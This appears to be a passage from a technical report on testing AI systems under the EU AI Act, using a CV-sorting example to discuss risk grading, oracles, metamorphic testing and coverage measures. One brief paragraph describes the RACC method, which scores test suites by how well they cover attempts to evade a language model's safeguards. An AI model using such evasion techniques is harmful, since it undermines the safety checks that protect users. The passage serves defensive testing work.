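IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours (about 11,000 years). Nobody can test a system for 11,000 years, so the standard also recommends more demanding software techniques at higher levels. The safety assessors must also be more independent, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation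 at level 4.

ISO 26262, which adapts this approach to cars, has levels A to D. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and by how hard it is for the driver to stay in control. A hazard with the highest rating on all three scales gets level D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough. Injecting faults into software, for example, is "highly recommended" at level D but only "recommended" at level A.

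The AI Act has no table that matches risk classes to test depth, so the provider must work out what depth is appropriate. Harmonised standards could add levels of test depth, and one on risk management (prEN 18228) is in preparation.

Since 2019, Canada has graded software that makes decisions about people. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies must complete before they automate such a decision. The questionnaire has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it, and the answers place the project on one of four levels. Level I requires basic documentation. Level IV, which might apply to parole decisions, requires outside peer review, a human who can override the system, and yearly recertification. The scheme covers only the federal government, and these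 requirements concern review and oversight more than the amount of testing.

A provider could borrow from these schemes, but not all of their rules suit learned components. For example, a rule that tests must run every statement is demanding for hand-written software but may be easy to meet for a neural network, which can run nearly all of its code when processing a single CV. Independent checks and more frequent retesting carry over more easily.

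### Multiplying, or starting with severity

DO-178C sets the level by severity, regardless of how likely the software is to fail. ISO 26262 combines severity with two other ratings. The Act's definition of risk does not explain how to combine probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the choice of method can change which systems count as high-risk. That choice can also change what a provider tests first.

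In the following example, the software company behind the three recruitment systems estimates how often each failure would occur in a year, then gives it a severity weight on the company's own scale. The totals match the 1% error rates used earlier.

| Failure | Cases a year | Severity | Product | Rank by product | Rank by severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter rejects a suitable applicant because of a disability | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
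| Sorter rejects a suitable applicant for another reason | 190 | 30 | 5,700 | 1 | 2 |
| Chatbot gives a wrong deadline | 30 | 30 | 900 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot is wrong about pay or documents | 570 | 3 | 1,710 | 3 | 4 |
| Filter misplaces a message | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 2 | 5 |

If the company divided 100 days of testing in proportion to the products, the spam filter would get 30 days and discrimination against disabled applicants about 8. Under the severity-first method, discrimination comes first and the filter last. If two failures are equally severe, the more frequent one comes first in the table.

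Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first. It bans police from using real-time face recognition in public, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is. Annex III lists uses that could seriously affect people, and probability matters mainly afterwards, when a provider argues that its system poses little risk. Gasiola and colleagues add that because probability takes a lot of resources to measure, a regulator could estimate it only for systems above a certain severity. In the example, with a cut-off at 30, the company could skip two of the five estimates.

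The severity-first method can also miss a large harm that builds up from many small ones. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so a provider that looked only at the severity of a single post would underestimate the total effect. They recommend making estimates under several interpretations. In this example, the provider would then at least see that its two rankings disagree.

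The numbers are also easy to manipulate. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking": providers choose the interpretation that suits them, and their system may end up in too low a class. The sorter's wrongful rejections show how much room there is:

- The chance that a given application leads to a wrongful rejection is 1% (200 of 20,000).
- The chance that a given suitable applicant is rejected is 5% (200 of 4,000).
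- The chance that the sorter wrongly rejects somebody during the year is practically 100%.

All three figures are correct, but a provider that wanted to look safe would quote the first. It could also avoid collecting data, because a naive reading of the evidence gives a harm that nobody has observed a probability of zero. A sorter that fails in 5% of cases would still pass all 50 tests about one time in thirteen. The severity weights are just as flexible. If the company had given discrimination a weight of 600 instead of 100, discrimination would have ranked first by either method.

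A provider can reduce this problem by recording its definitions, weights and estimates before testing, much as it must set its thresholds in advance. An outsider can then at least see which choices determined the ranking.

### An illustrative test plan

The following example plan is based first on severity and second on frequency. The Act does not prescribe any of its numbers, and another provider could defend different ones. The plan assumes that the company sells the sorter only for warehouse jobs.

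| Failure | Severity | Test before sale | Threshold | Tester and retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter rejects someone because of a disability | Very high | 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a sign of disability | Different decisions in at most 0.5% of pairs | Outside company; after every model change |
| Sorter rejects a suitable applicant for another reason | High | 1,500 suitable past applicants, from packers to shift managers | At most 3% rejected overall, and 5% for any one job | Separate team; after every model change and every quarter |
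| Employer uses the sorter for nursing jobs | High | 300 nursing applications | None; the result helps the company choose between a warning and a technical block | Separate team; every year |
| Chatbot gives a wrong deadline | High | 500 questions about real vacancies, in varied wording | No wrong answers | Separate team; every week, automatically |
| Chatbot denies being a machine | Medium | 300 ways of asking | No denials | Developer; after every model change |
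| Chatbot is wrong about pay or documents | Medium | 200 questions | At most 2% wrong | Developer; after every model change |
| Filter misplaces a message | Low | 200 recent messages | At most 2% misplaced | Developer; every year |

The chatbot's answers about deadlines get stricter tests than its legal class would suggest, because a wrong deadline can make someone lose the chance of a job, just as a wrongful rejection can.

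The sorter in the running example rejects 5% of suitable applicants, so it would probably fail the second test. The company would have to improve it and test again. The nursing test has no threshold because it covers foreseeable misuse rather than the intended purpose. If the sorter rejected 30% of suitable nurses, a sentence in the manual would hardly be enough. The company might block nursing vacancies and would then need to test the block.

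Changing the design sometimes takes less work than testing more deeply. A chatbot that gets one deadline in 500 wrong would pass the 500-question test more than a third of the time. Instead of asking many more questions, the company could have ordinary code copy the deadline from the vacancy database into the answer, and check the copying with a few conventional tests. The learned component would still have to identify which vacancy the applicant means, so the company could concentrate its remaining tests on that.

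### A published map from duties to tests

Because the plan starts from failures, it could miss a legal duty that none of the listed failures involves. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirements for high-risk systems instead. It divides them into 11 groups, such as human oversight, robustness and record-keeping, and matches each group with methods of checking it. It distinguishes controls, which are mostly safeguards and procedures set up in advance, from tests, which examine how the system behaves. It also notes whether a method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

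Only about a fifth of the 66 methods that Buscemi and colleagues list are tests. The robustness group has the most, including stress tests, simulated attacks and checks for changes in the incoming data. The groups for quality management and record-keeping contain only controls. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one control is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time, but a tester could also try this out. For the sorter, that would mean asking recruiters to reverse a rejection and checking that the applicant is invited.

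They apply the map to software that a Swedish car manufacturer is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside its vehicles. The developers ran early versions under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system in several ways, including with manipulated clock-synchronisation messages. The software sends uncertain detections to a person for review. If the model fails or its confidence drops, the system is meant to switch to simpler rules.

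The case shows how a broad duty such as robustness can become a list of specific tests. It is less useful for deciding how much to test, because Buscemi and colleagues do not report detection rates, thresholds or numbers of test cases. Their table also mixes finished work with instructions for later, such as monitoring the network traffic for changes. They leave it to future research to decide which requirements should come first, and they deliberately exclude industry standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, which do grade rigour. The case is also an imperfect legal fit, because most of the Act does not apply directly to cars.

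A provider could use both methods together. For the sorter, it would use the map to add checks of logging, staff responsibilities and data records to the test plan, and the ranking of failures to decide how thorough each test should be.

### The dispute over fixed classes

Unlike risk-based testing, the Act's risk classes mostly do not adjust to the individual system. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for relying on a predefined list of typical high-risk uses instead of assessing each case. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

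According to Ebers, the Annex III list is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. Software that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text can fall under Annex III because of the field people use it in, and the provider must then show that it is harmless. By contrast, a robot that talks to elderly people in care may fall outside the high-risk rules if it does not count as a medical device, even though it could affect their health. Ebers also finds no official explanation of how legislators applied their own criteria to choose the areas in Annex III, and regards the risk categories as largely the result of political compromise.

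One advantage of fixed classes is that a company that wants to sell a CV sorter can read Annex III before it writes any code and know that the high-risk rules will apply, without estimating the probability of harm for a product that does not exist yet. Sorting systems by their use is also cheap, whereas Gasiola and colleagues point out that measuring probability can require extensive tests and huge amounts of data, which small companies can least afford. A fixed list also limits risk hacking, because similar CV sorters end up in the same class whatever risk formula each company prefers.

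Even Ebers accepts that the Act leaves room for adjustment within the high-risk class. For example, it requires human oversight to be proportionate to the risks and accuracy to be "appropriate". A provider whose system turns out to be fairly harmless can therefore justify lighter tests, although it still has to write the documentation. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because the Act's testing rules do not apply to a system outside the high-risk class, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

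Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk class if they do one of four limited jobs and pose no significant risk. The provider must make and document the case for the exemption. Ebers objects that this puts the burden of proof on the provider, while Gasiola and colleagues worry that a provider could use its discretion to escape the rules. Both concerns are reasonable, but easing the provider's burden would also make the exemption easier to abuse.

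Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) as allowing a low probability of harm to take a system out of the high-risk class. This fits the article's condition that the system pose no significant risk. But the four limited jobs describe what a system does, so a low error rate alone does not exempt it. Because the sorter profiles applicants, it would remain high-risk even if it made only one mistake a year.

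Test results can still support a claim under Article 6(3). Suppose the company also sells a tool that finds duplicate applications and merges them. This is probably a narrow procedural task, but if the tool merged the applications of two sisters with the same surname and address, one of them could be left out of the competition. The company could test the tool on a few hundred pairs of applications from similar but different people and keep the results with its documentation. If the tool often merged these pairs, the company would struggle to argue that it posed no significant risk.

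## Deciding whether an output is correct when there is no specification

A threshold such as "at most 3% of suitable applicants rejected" is useful only if testers can recognise a wrongful rejection. Errors are fairly easy to recognise in the tool that merges duplicate applications, because two applications either come from the same person or do not. The sorter is harder to check because nobody has written down exactly which applicants deserve an interview. Testers call this the oracle problem. They cannot easily determine the expected result, so they do not know whether a test has passed. ISO/IEC technical report TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), describes it as the main challenge in testing AI systems.

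### What conventional testing takes for granted

Conventional testing starts from a written specification, but a job advertisement that asks for "good communication skills" does not define which CVs demonstrate them. The developer of a learned component fills this gap with examples, so the training data, including their mistakes, become the nearest thing to a specification. If past recruiters undervalued people who changed careers, a model that copies their decisions will match the data and undervalue those people too.

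Testers also expect each case to have one known right answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that language models produce open-ended text, and several versions may be acceptable. If an applicant asks which documents to send, the chatbot can answer correctly in many ways. A program that compared each reply with one stored sentence would reject nearly all the correct answers.

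Ordinary code that checks a deadline gives the same result every time, but a language model may not, even with random word choice switched off. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, therefore sent each of their 210 CVs to each of four models 20 times. Suppose a CV sorter invites a suitable applicant in 14 runs out of 20. A single test would pass 70% of the time, and the provider would have to decide in advance whether 14 out of 20 is good enough.

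When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the failure to a faulty line of code. Terragni notes that when a language model fails, the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data that the tester has never seen. There is no single line to correct, but the provider can reword the instructions to the model, filter its output or retrain it.

### Where ordinary tests still work

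Much of the sorter is ordinary code that reads the uploaded PDF, passes the text to the model, stores the answer and displays it to recruiters. Unit tests check one piece of this code by itself, integration tests check that the pieces work together, and interface tests check the data that pass between them. TR 29119-11 keeps these test levels for AI systems.

For many of these tests, the tester can replace the model with a few lines of code that always return a chosen answer. If the answer is "interview", the applicant must appear on the interview list. If it is "maybe", or if no answer arrives, the application must go to a person. The tester knows the correct outcome in each case, and the test gives the same result every time.

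The data pipeline needs similar tests. They can check that each past decision belongs to the right application, that nobody appears in both the training and the test data, and that PDF conversion loses no text. Conversion errors can look like model errors. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) simulated conversion errors by disturbing the layout of CVs without changing the facts. One small model then changed its ranking in 47% of comparisons between two candidates.

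A provider can also move part of the sorter's work into ordinary code, as with the chatbot's deadlines. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had language models extract facts from a case and let a fixed program make the decision. For seven of nine models, irrelevant details then changed fewer decisions. The rate of changed decisions fell from 5.3% to 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently. In the sorter, the model could identify whether an applicant has a forklift licence, and code could apply the employer's rule about licences, which the employer would first have to write.

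### Asking people for the right answer

Human judgement is the most direct substitute for a specification. The provider samples applications that were not used to develop the model and gives them to two recruiters, along with the job descriptions and written criteria. The recruiters decide independently, without seeing the sorter's decisions, and a third recruiter settles any disagreement. The tester then compares the sorter's decisions with the recruiters' final decisions.

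Having recruiters judge which applicants are suitable takes a lot of time. The sample test plan for the sorter requires 1,500 suitable applicants. If one applicant in five is suitable, recruiters must read about 7,500 applications. If two recruiters each read every application, at five minutes per application, they would need 1,250 hours in total. Using the decisions already in the archive would take far less time, but those decisions show only whom recruiters invited, and some rejected applicants may have been suitable.

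Experts also disagree. Roy and colleagues built pairs of CVs in which one version had more of the qualifications the job required, then asked 15 specialists to check them. The average agreement score was 81%, although the pairs were designed to have a clear order. Real applications, which differ in many ways at once, are probably harder to judge.

An accuracy figure is harder to interpret when experts disagree about the right answers. Suppose two recruiters give different answers on 100 of 1,000 applications. The sorter can match only one of them each time, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 95%. Excluding the disputed cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones, would make the result look better than it should. A fairer report would give separate figures for agreed and disputed cases. As with any metric, the provider should choose its method before it sees the results.

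### Comparing several models

Differential testing, also called back-to-back testing, uses a second system to find cases worth checking. Both systems process the same applications, and a person reviews the ones where their outputs differ. TR 29119-11 calls the second system a pseudo-oracle because its outputs are used for comparison even though they may be wrong.

Suppose the sorter misjudges 10 of 1,000 applications and a second model misjudges 30, including 4 of the same ones. The two models disagree on 32 applications. A recruiter who rereads these 32 finds 6 of the sorter's 10 errors without reading the other 968, but misses the 4 shared errors. Models trained on similar data are likely to share more errors, so a pseudo-oracle from an independent team is better than one closely related to the sorter.

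Frequent disagreement is a problem too. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed in their final judgements on 39% of the CVs. At that rate, recruiters would have to reread 7,800 of the sorter's 20,000 applications a year.

Comparing models' scores can add false disagreements. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score out of 100 that best separated its own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. This cutoff ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a score of 60 could mean "shortlist" from one model and "reject" from another. Testers should compare decisions, or adjust the scores before comparing them.

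Comparing outputs with a pseudo-oracle's is probably most useful when the provider updates its model. The old version can then be the pseudo-oracle, and recruiters need to read only the applications on which the two versions disagree.

### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. This requires neither labelled answers nor a second model. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 8,317 can still check that a program gives the same result for −8,317. Terragni traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu.

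The rule that connects the two results is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it, in the case of two inputs, as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

A tester runs the system f on an original input x₁ and a changed input x₂. If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related by Rₒ. A violation is a pair of inputs for which Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not. Once the tester has written both relations, a program can apply them to any number of inputs.

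These four relations would suit the sorter:

| Change to the application | What must hold | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the applicant's name | Same decision | The old name remains in the email address, so the CV looks inconsistent |
| Turn bullet points into paragraphs | Same decision | The rewrite drops a qualification |
| Remove a required qualification | A rejection must not become an interview | The deleted line also contained something unfavourable |
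| Add a preferred qualification | An interview must not become a rejection | The applicant now looks overqualified |

Chen and Xiao tested whether six small language models ranked candidates the same way after their CVs were reworded. They rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates in four ways and used an automatic check to discard rewrites that altered the facts. Depending on the model, the ranking of two candidates changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a fifth of the original pairs were equally qualified, and a tiny change in score is enough to alter their order.

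The third relation is weak because a model that ignored qualifications would satisfy it. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the engineer every time. A stricter relation would require the model to change its decision from interview to rejection once all the required qualifications are removed.

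A relation is a small piece of specification, and people can dispute it. Basu and Chakraborty treated a credential's prestige as irrelevant, and changing it altered 10.9% of decisions in their hiring scenarios. An employer might argue that a degree from a more selective university is relevant evidence. The provider therefore needs to justify each relation for the job in question.

### A name test for the sorter

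For the name test, the relation is that two applications that differ only in the applicant's name must receive the same decision. The provider could test it as follows:

1. Take 1,000 past applications and find the name wherever it occurs, including in the email address, file name and references.
2. Make one version with a German name and one with a Turkish name. Keep the applicant's gender the same, so that titles and pronouns need not change, and use many different names.
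3. Check automatically that the two versions are otherwise identical.
4. Run both versions with the same job description and settings, then run the German version again.
5. Count how many decisions differ between the two names, and how many differ between the two identical runs.

Suppose 24 of 1,000 decisions change when only the name changes, and 9 change when the sorter reads the same version again. The violation rate is 2.4%, but about 0.9 percentage points of that could be ordinary instability. The sorter rejects the version with the Turkish name in 18 of the 24 violations and the version with the German name in the other 6. If names had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2% of such tests, so the provider would have good reason to investigate.

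Controls matter because small rates of changed decisions are easy to misread. Across 11 models and ten fields, Basu and Chakraborty found that changing names or other demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average. About 5% of decisions changed in control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. Without the controls, a reader might have taken the 2.2% as proof of discrimination.

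A violation proves that the sorter treated identical qualifications differently, so at least one of the decisions was wrong. A recruiter still has to read the application to find out which, because if the applicant was unsuitable, the mistake was the invitation.

A single violation also does not prove that the name caused the change. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million CV summaries under names associated with eight groups and ran every version twice. Where a new name strongly altered the tone of the sentence assessing the applicant, a rerun without changing the name also did so in 72% to 88% of cases, so most of these summaries were unstable regardless of the name change. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using reruns as a cheap way to choose applications for human review.

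Even when an effect is consistent, its cause can be hard to identify. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name can mix ancestry or class with other cultural cues. Changing more than the name makes the cause even harder to identify. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, with different names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates. Keita and colleagues then varied the parts separately on 300 CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained only about a third to three fifths of the gap. The descriptions explained the rest.

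A low violation rate does not show that the sorter makes good decisions, because a program that rejected everybody would pass every name test. Chen and Xiao also tried a simple keyword-matching program. Its rankings changed in only 4% of comparisons, but it put the stronger candidate first less than half the time. The name test also does not show whether the sorter makes more mistakes about one group's real applications. Checking that requires separate error rates for each group.

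### How often the alarms are false

Cho and colleagues measured how far testers can trust violations of metamorphic relations. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of these relations. They used them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four language tasks, including answering questions about a text and judging whether a review is positive. The models' outputs violated the relation in 99,099 of 561,267 tests (18%). The violation rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

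They then checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper about the software they used, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The hand-checked sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all 99,099 violations may differ from 62%.

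The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. In a question about Chile, one supposed spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader would be unlikely to recognise. Others came from comparing the outputs. A model might call Charles II the "son" of Charles I and later his "successor", and both are correct. The sorter avoids this second problem because it has only two possible outputs.

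Repeating a test does not separate real faults from false alarms. When Cho and colleagues ran each test that had shown a violation ten times in total, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time. Among false alarms caused by a faulty input, 46% recurred every time, because the same bad input tends to produce the same misleading result.

The datasets also contained correct answers, so metamorphic testing could be compared with ordinary labelled tests. The models' original answers were wrong in about 37% of cases, and metamorphic testing missed nearly three quarters of these errors, often because the changed input produced a similar wrong answer. In another 11% of cases, it reported a fault although the original answer was right. Some of these were false alarms, but others were real faults that appeared only after the input had changed. The two methods therefore work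 best together, since each finds faults that the other misses.

All three models were old by late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Newer models do not remove the main causes of the false alarms, which are ambiguous language and imperfect test programs. Terragni recommends that companies start with five to ten relations specific to their system and track the failure rate after each change. False alarms matter less for this purpose, because a sudden rise in the failure rate is informative even if some of the violations are not real.

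### How the testing standards have adapted

TR 29119-11 extends the general software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. It covers differential and metamorphic testing and ways to measure how much of a neural network the tests activate. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It calls a wrongly reported failure a "false negative", while Cho and colleagues, like most researchers, call it a false positive. ISO/IEC still lists the 2020 edition as published and its latest review as closed.

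The 42119 series is newer and includes requirements. ISO/IEC published Part 2, an overview of AI testing, in November 2025. The final draft has separate groups of tests for data quality and for AI models, in addition to the common types of software test. For the sorter, this would mean testing the archive of past applications and the model, as well as the finished product.

Other parts are at earlier stages. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including mathematical methods and simulation, and its second draft reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). ISO/IEC registered Part 7, on red-teaming, as a project in April 2025. It lists Part 8, on systems that generate text from prompts, as a working group's draft.

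These documents are international standards work, not harmonised European standards, so following them does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A provider could still cite them as evidence that its test methods reflect the state of the art, but it would have to choose and defend its own relations, labels and thresholds.

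## Measuring what the tests cover

A tester who can recognise a wrong answer still has to decide which inputs to try. Test coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests exercise, so a coverage figure means little without knowing what the set contains. For ordinary code, the set consists of parts of the program. Researchers have tried counting parts of the network in learned components, but the results have been disappointing. Counting kinds of input works better, though it requires someone to list the right kinds.

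### Code coverage

Suppose the sorter contains this rule in ordinary code:

```
queue = "model"
if scanned and (short or foreign):
    queue = "recruiter"
```

An application goes straight to a recruiter if the CV is a scan and its text is either very short or not in German. The model handles all other applications.

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. An application that meets all three conditions runs all three lines, so one test reaches 100%. Branch coverage also requires the tests to make the decision both true and false, so the tester adds an application that meets none of the conditions.

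Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software, would expose the mistake. The tester must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | Scanned | Short | Foreign | Correct queue |
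|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Recruiter |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Model |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Model |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Recruiter |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the third. With the mistyped rule, tests 1 and 4 would fail.

Tests can reach full coverage without checking the results. A test that runs all three lines but never checks the queue would pass whatever the rule did. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating tests automatically, describes mutation testing as a more fault-oriented measure. The tester plants small faults, such as `and` for `or`, and counts how many make at least one test fail. This takes more computing time, but studies have found that the resulting score is strongly related to how well the tests detect real faults.

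Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because nearly all of the code runs for every input. A well-trained classifier would run the same lines as one with random parameters. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors, and found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in all of them.

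### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that turns the numbers it receives into one output, and it counts as activated if that output exceeds a threshold t. For a set T of test inputs and a set N of neurons, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

If a photo of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, neuron coverage is 62.5%. A second photo that activates two of the other three raises it to 87.5%. The ten random inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. Pei and colleagues reasoned that the neurons no test has activated may contain untested learned rules.

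Their program, also called DeepXplore, searches for inputs that activate such neurons and reveal errors. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It then changes the input in small steps to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in the original answer c. The first two terms reward inputs for which network j no longer gives this answer but the others still do. The last term rewards a higher output from a neuron n that has not yet been activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. Further rules keep the inputs realistic, for example by allowing only the brightness of a photo to change.

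The program found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed. In one case, darkening a photo slightly made a steering network turn right into a guardrail instead of left. But these results do not show that neuron coverage was responsible, because the program was also searching directly for disagreement. Pei and colleagues tested the effect of neuron coverage on handwritten digits by setting λ₂ to zero. In the first of three runs, including neuron coverage made the inputs more varied but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. They considered the reduction acceptable, since many disagreements can have the same cause.

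Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, beginning with the DeepGauge set by Ma and Juefei-Xu (2018). The main variants are:

- *K-multisection coverage* divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts outputs above or below that range, and *strong activation coverage* counts only those above it.
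- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
- *Surprise coverage* measures how much the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data.
- *Sign-sign coverage* adapts MC/DC. It checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed four coverage criteria modelled on MC/DC because conventional measures cannot be applied directly to neural networks.

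### Does higher neuron coverage find more errors?

In a preliminary study, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) throughout the space that these coverage measures define, while natural examples were sparse. They concluded that earlier successes probably came from the deliberate search for mistakes and had little to do with high coverage.

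Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial images by adding a term to increase neuron coverage. They used these methods to build 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer cars. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite, across the networks, attack methods and four activation thresholds.

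| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| Its images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| It produces a balanced range of answers | 3 | 21 |

The results also depended on the threshold. For one digit classifier, the correlation between coverage and failures was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and +0.76 at 0.2, so a tester who chose the threshold after seeing the results could have reported either a negative or a positive correlation.

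The experiment is better evidence against maximising neuron coverage than against measuring it. The added term competed with the attack, so the share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the term's weight rose from zero to the highest setting. This drop would produce negative correlations even if coverage were harmless. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

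Five years later, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed the connection between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the problems still unsolved.

For language models, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether coverage reflects errors. The study began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered versions that the model still got right or 5,000 that made it fail. If coverage reflected errors, the second group should have raised it much more. Averaged over all measures and types of model, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. In models such as BERT, an older language model, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 points with the altered texts the model got right and by 19.8 with those it got wrong.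 BERT had also reached 100% on the simplest measure with the original texts alone, so further tests could not raise it.

Ren and colleagues offer a partial defence of coverage. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage rose as expected when the texts became more varied, and in 30 it rose when they came from more categories. A tester could therefore use coverage to notice that a thousand test CVs are nearly all alike, though comparing the CVs themselves would probably take less work.

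A newer measure called NLC avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a provider could not set a target such as 90% in advance.

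Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, defend internal coverage but change what it measures. They argue that most neurons in a large language model are unrelated to safety and only add noise. Their method runs a small set of harmful requests through the model, finds the main directions in which its internal state varies, and measures how well a test suite covers these directions, separately and in combination. In their experiments, varied attempts to evade the model's safeguards raised the score, while duplicates and harmless requests did not. The method could help a company test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it gives wrong deadlines.

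All these measures require access to the model's internals. The company behind the sorter uses a licensed language model and may see only its outputs. Even with access, the company would struggle to justify a threshold for neuron coverage, because nobody has shown that a given percentage corresponds to an acceptable number of wrongful rejections.

### Covering the inputs

The company can instead list the conditions in which the sorter must work. Engineers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain. The definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Under the AI Act, a provider can start the list from the system's intended purpose.

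*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for aviation. Engineers group related parameters, study how they depend on one another, rule out impossible combinations, divide continuous parameters into ranges, and check which combinations the tests contain.

Suppose the company chooses ten factors for the sorter, with four values each. One factor is the job (packer, forklift driver, dispatcher or shift manager). Others include the file type, the language, the length of work experience and the longest career break. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, full combinations. At five minutes each, a recruiter would need more than 87,000 hours to judge one application for every combination.

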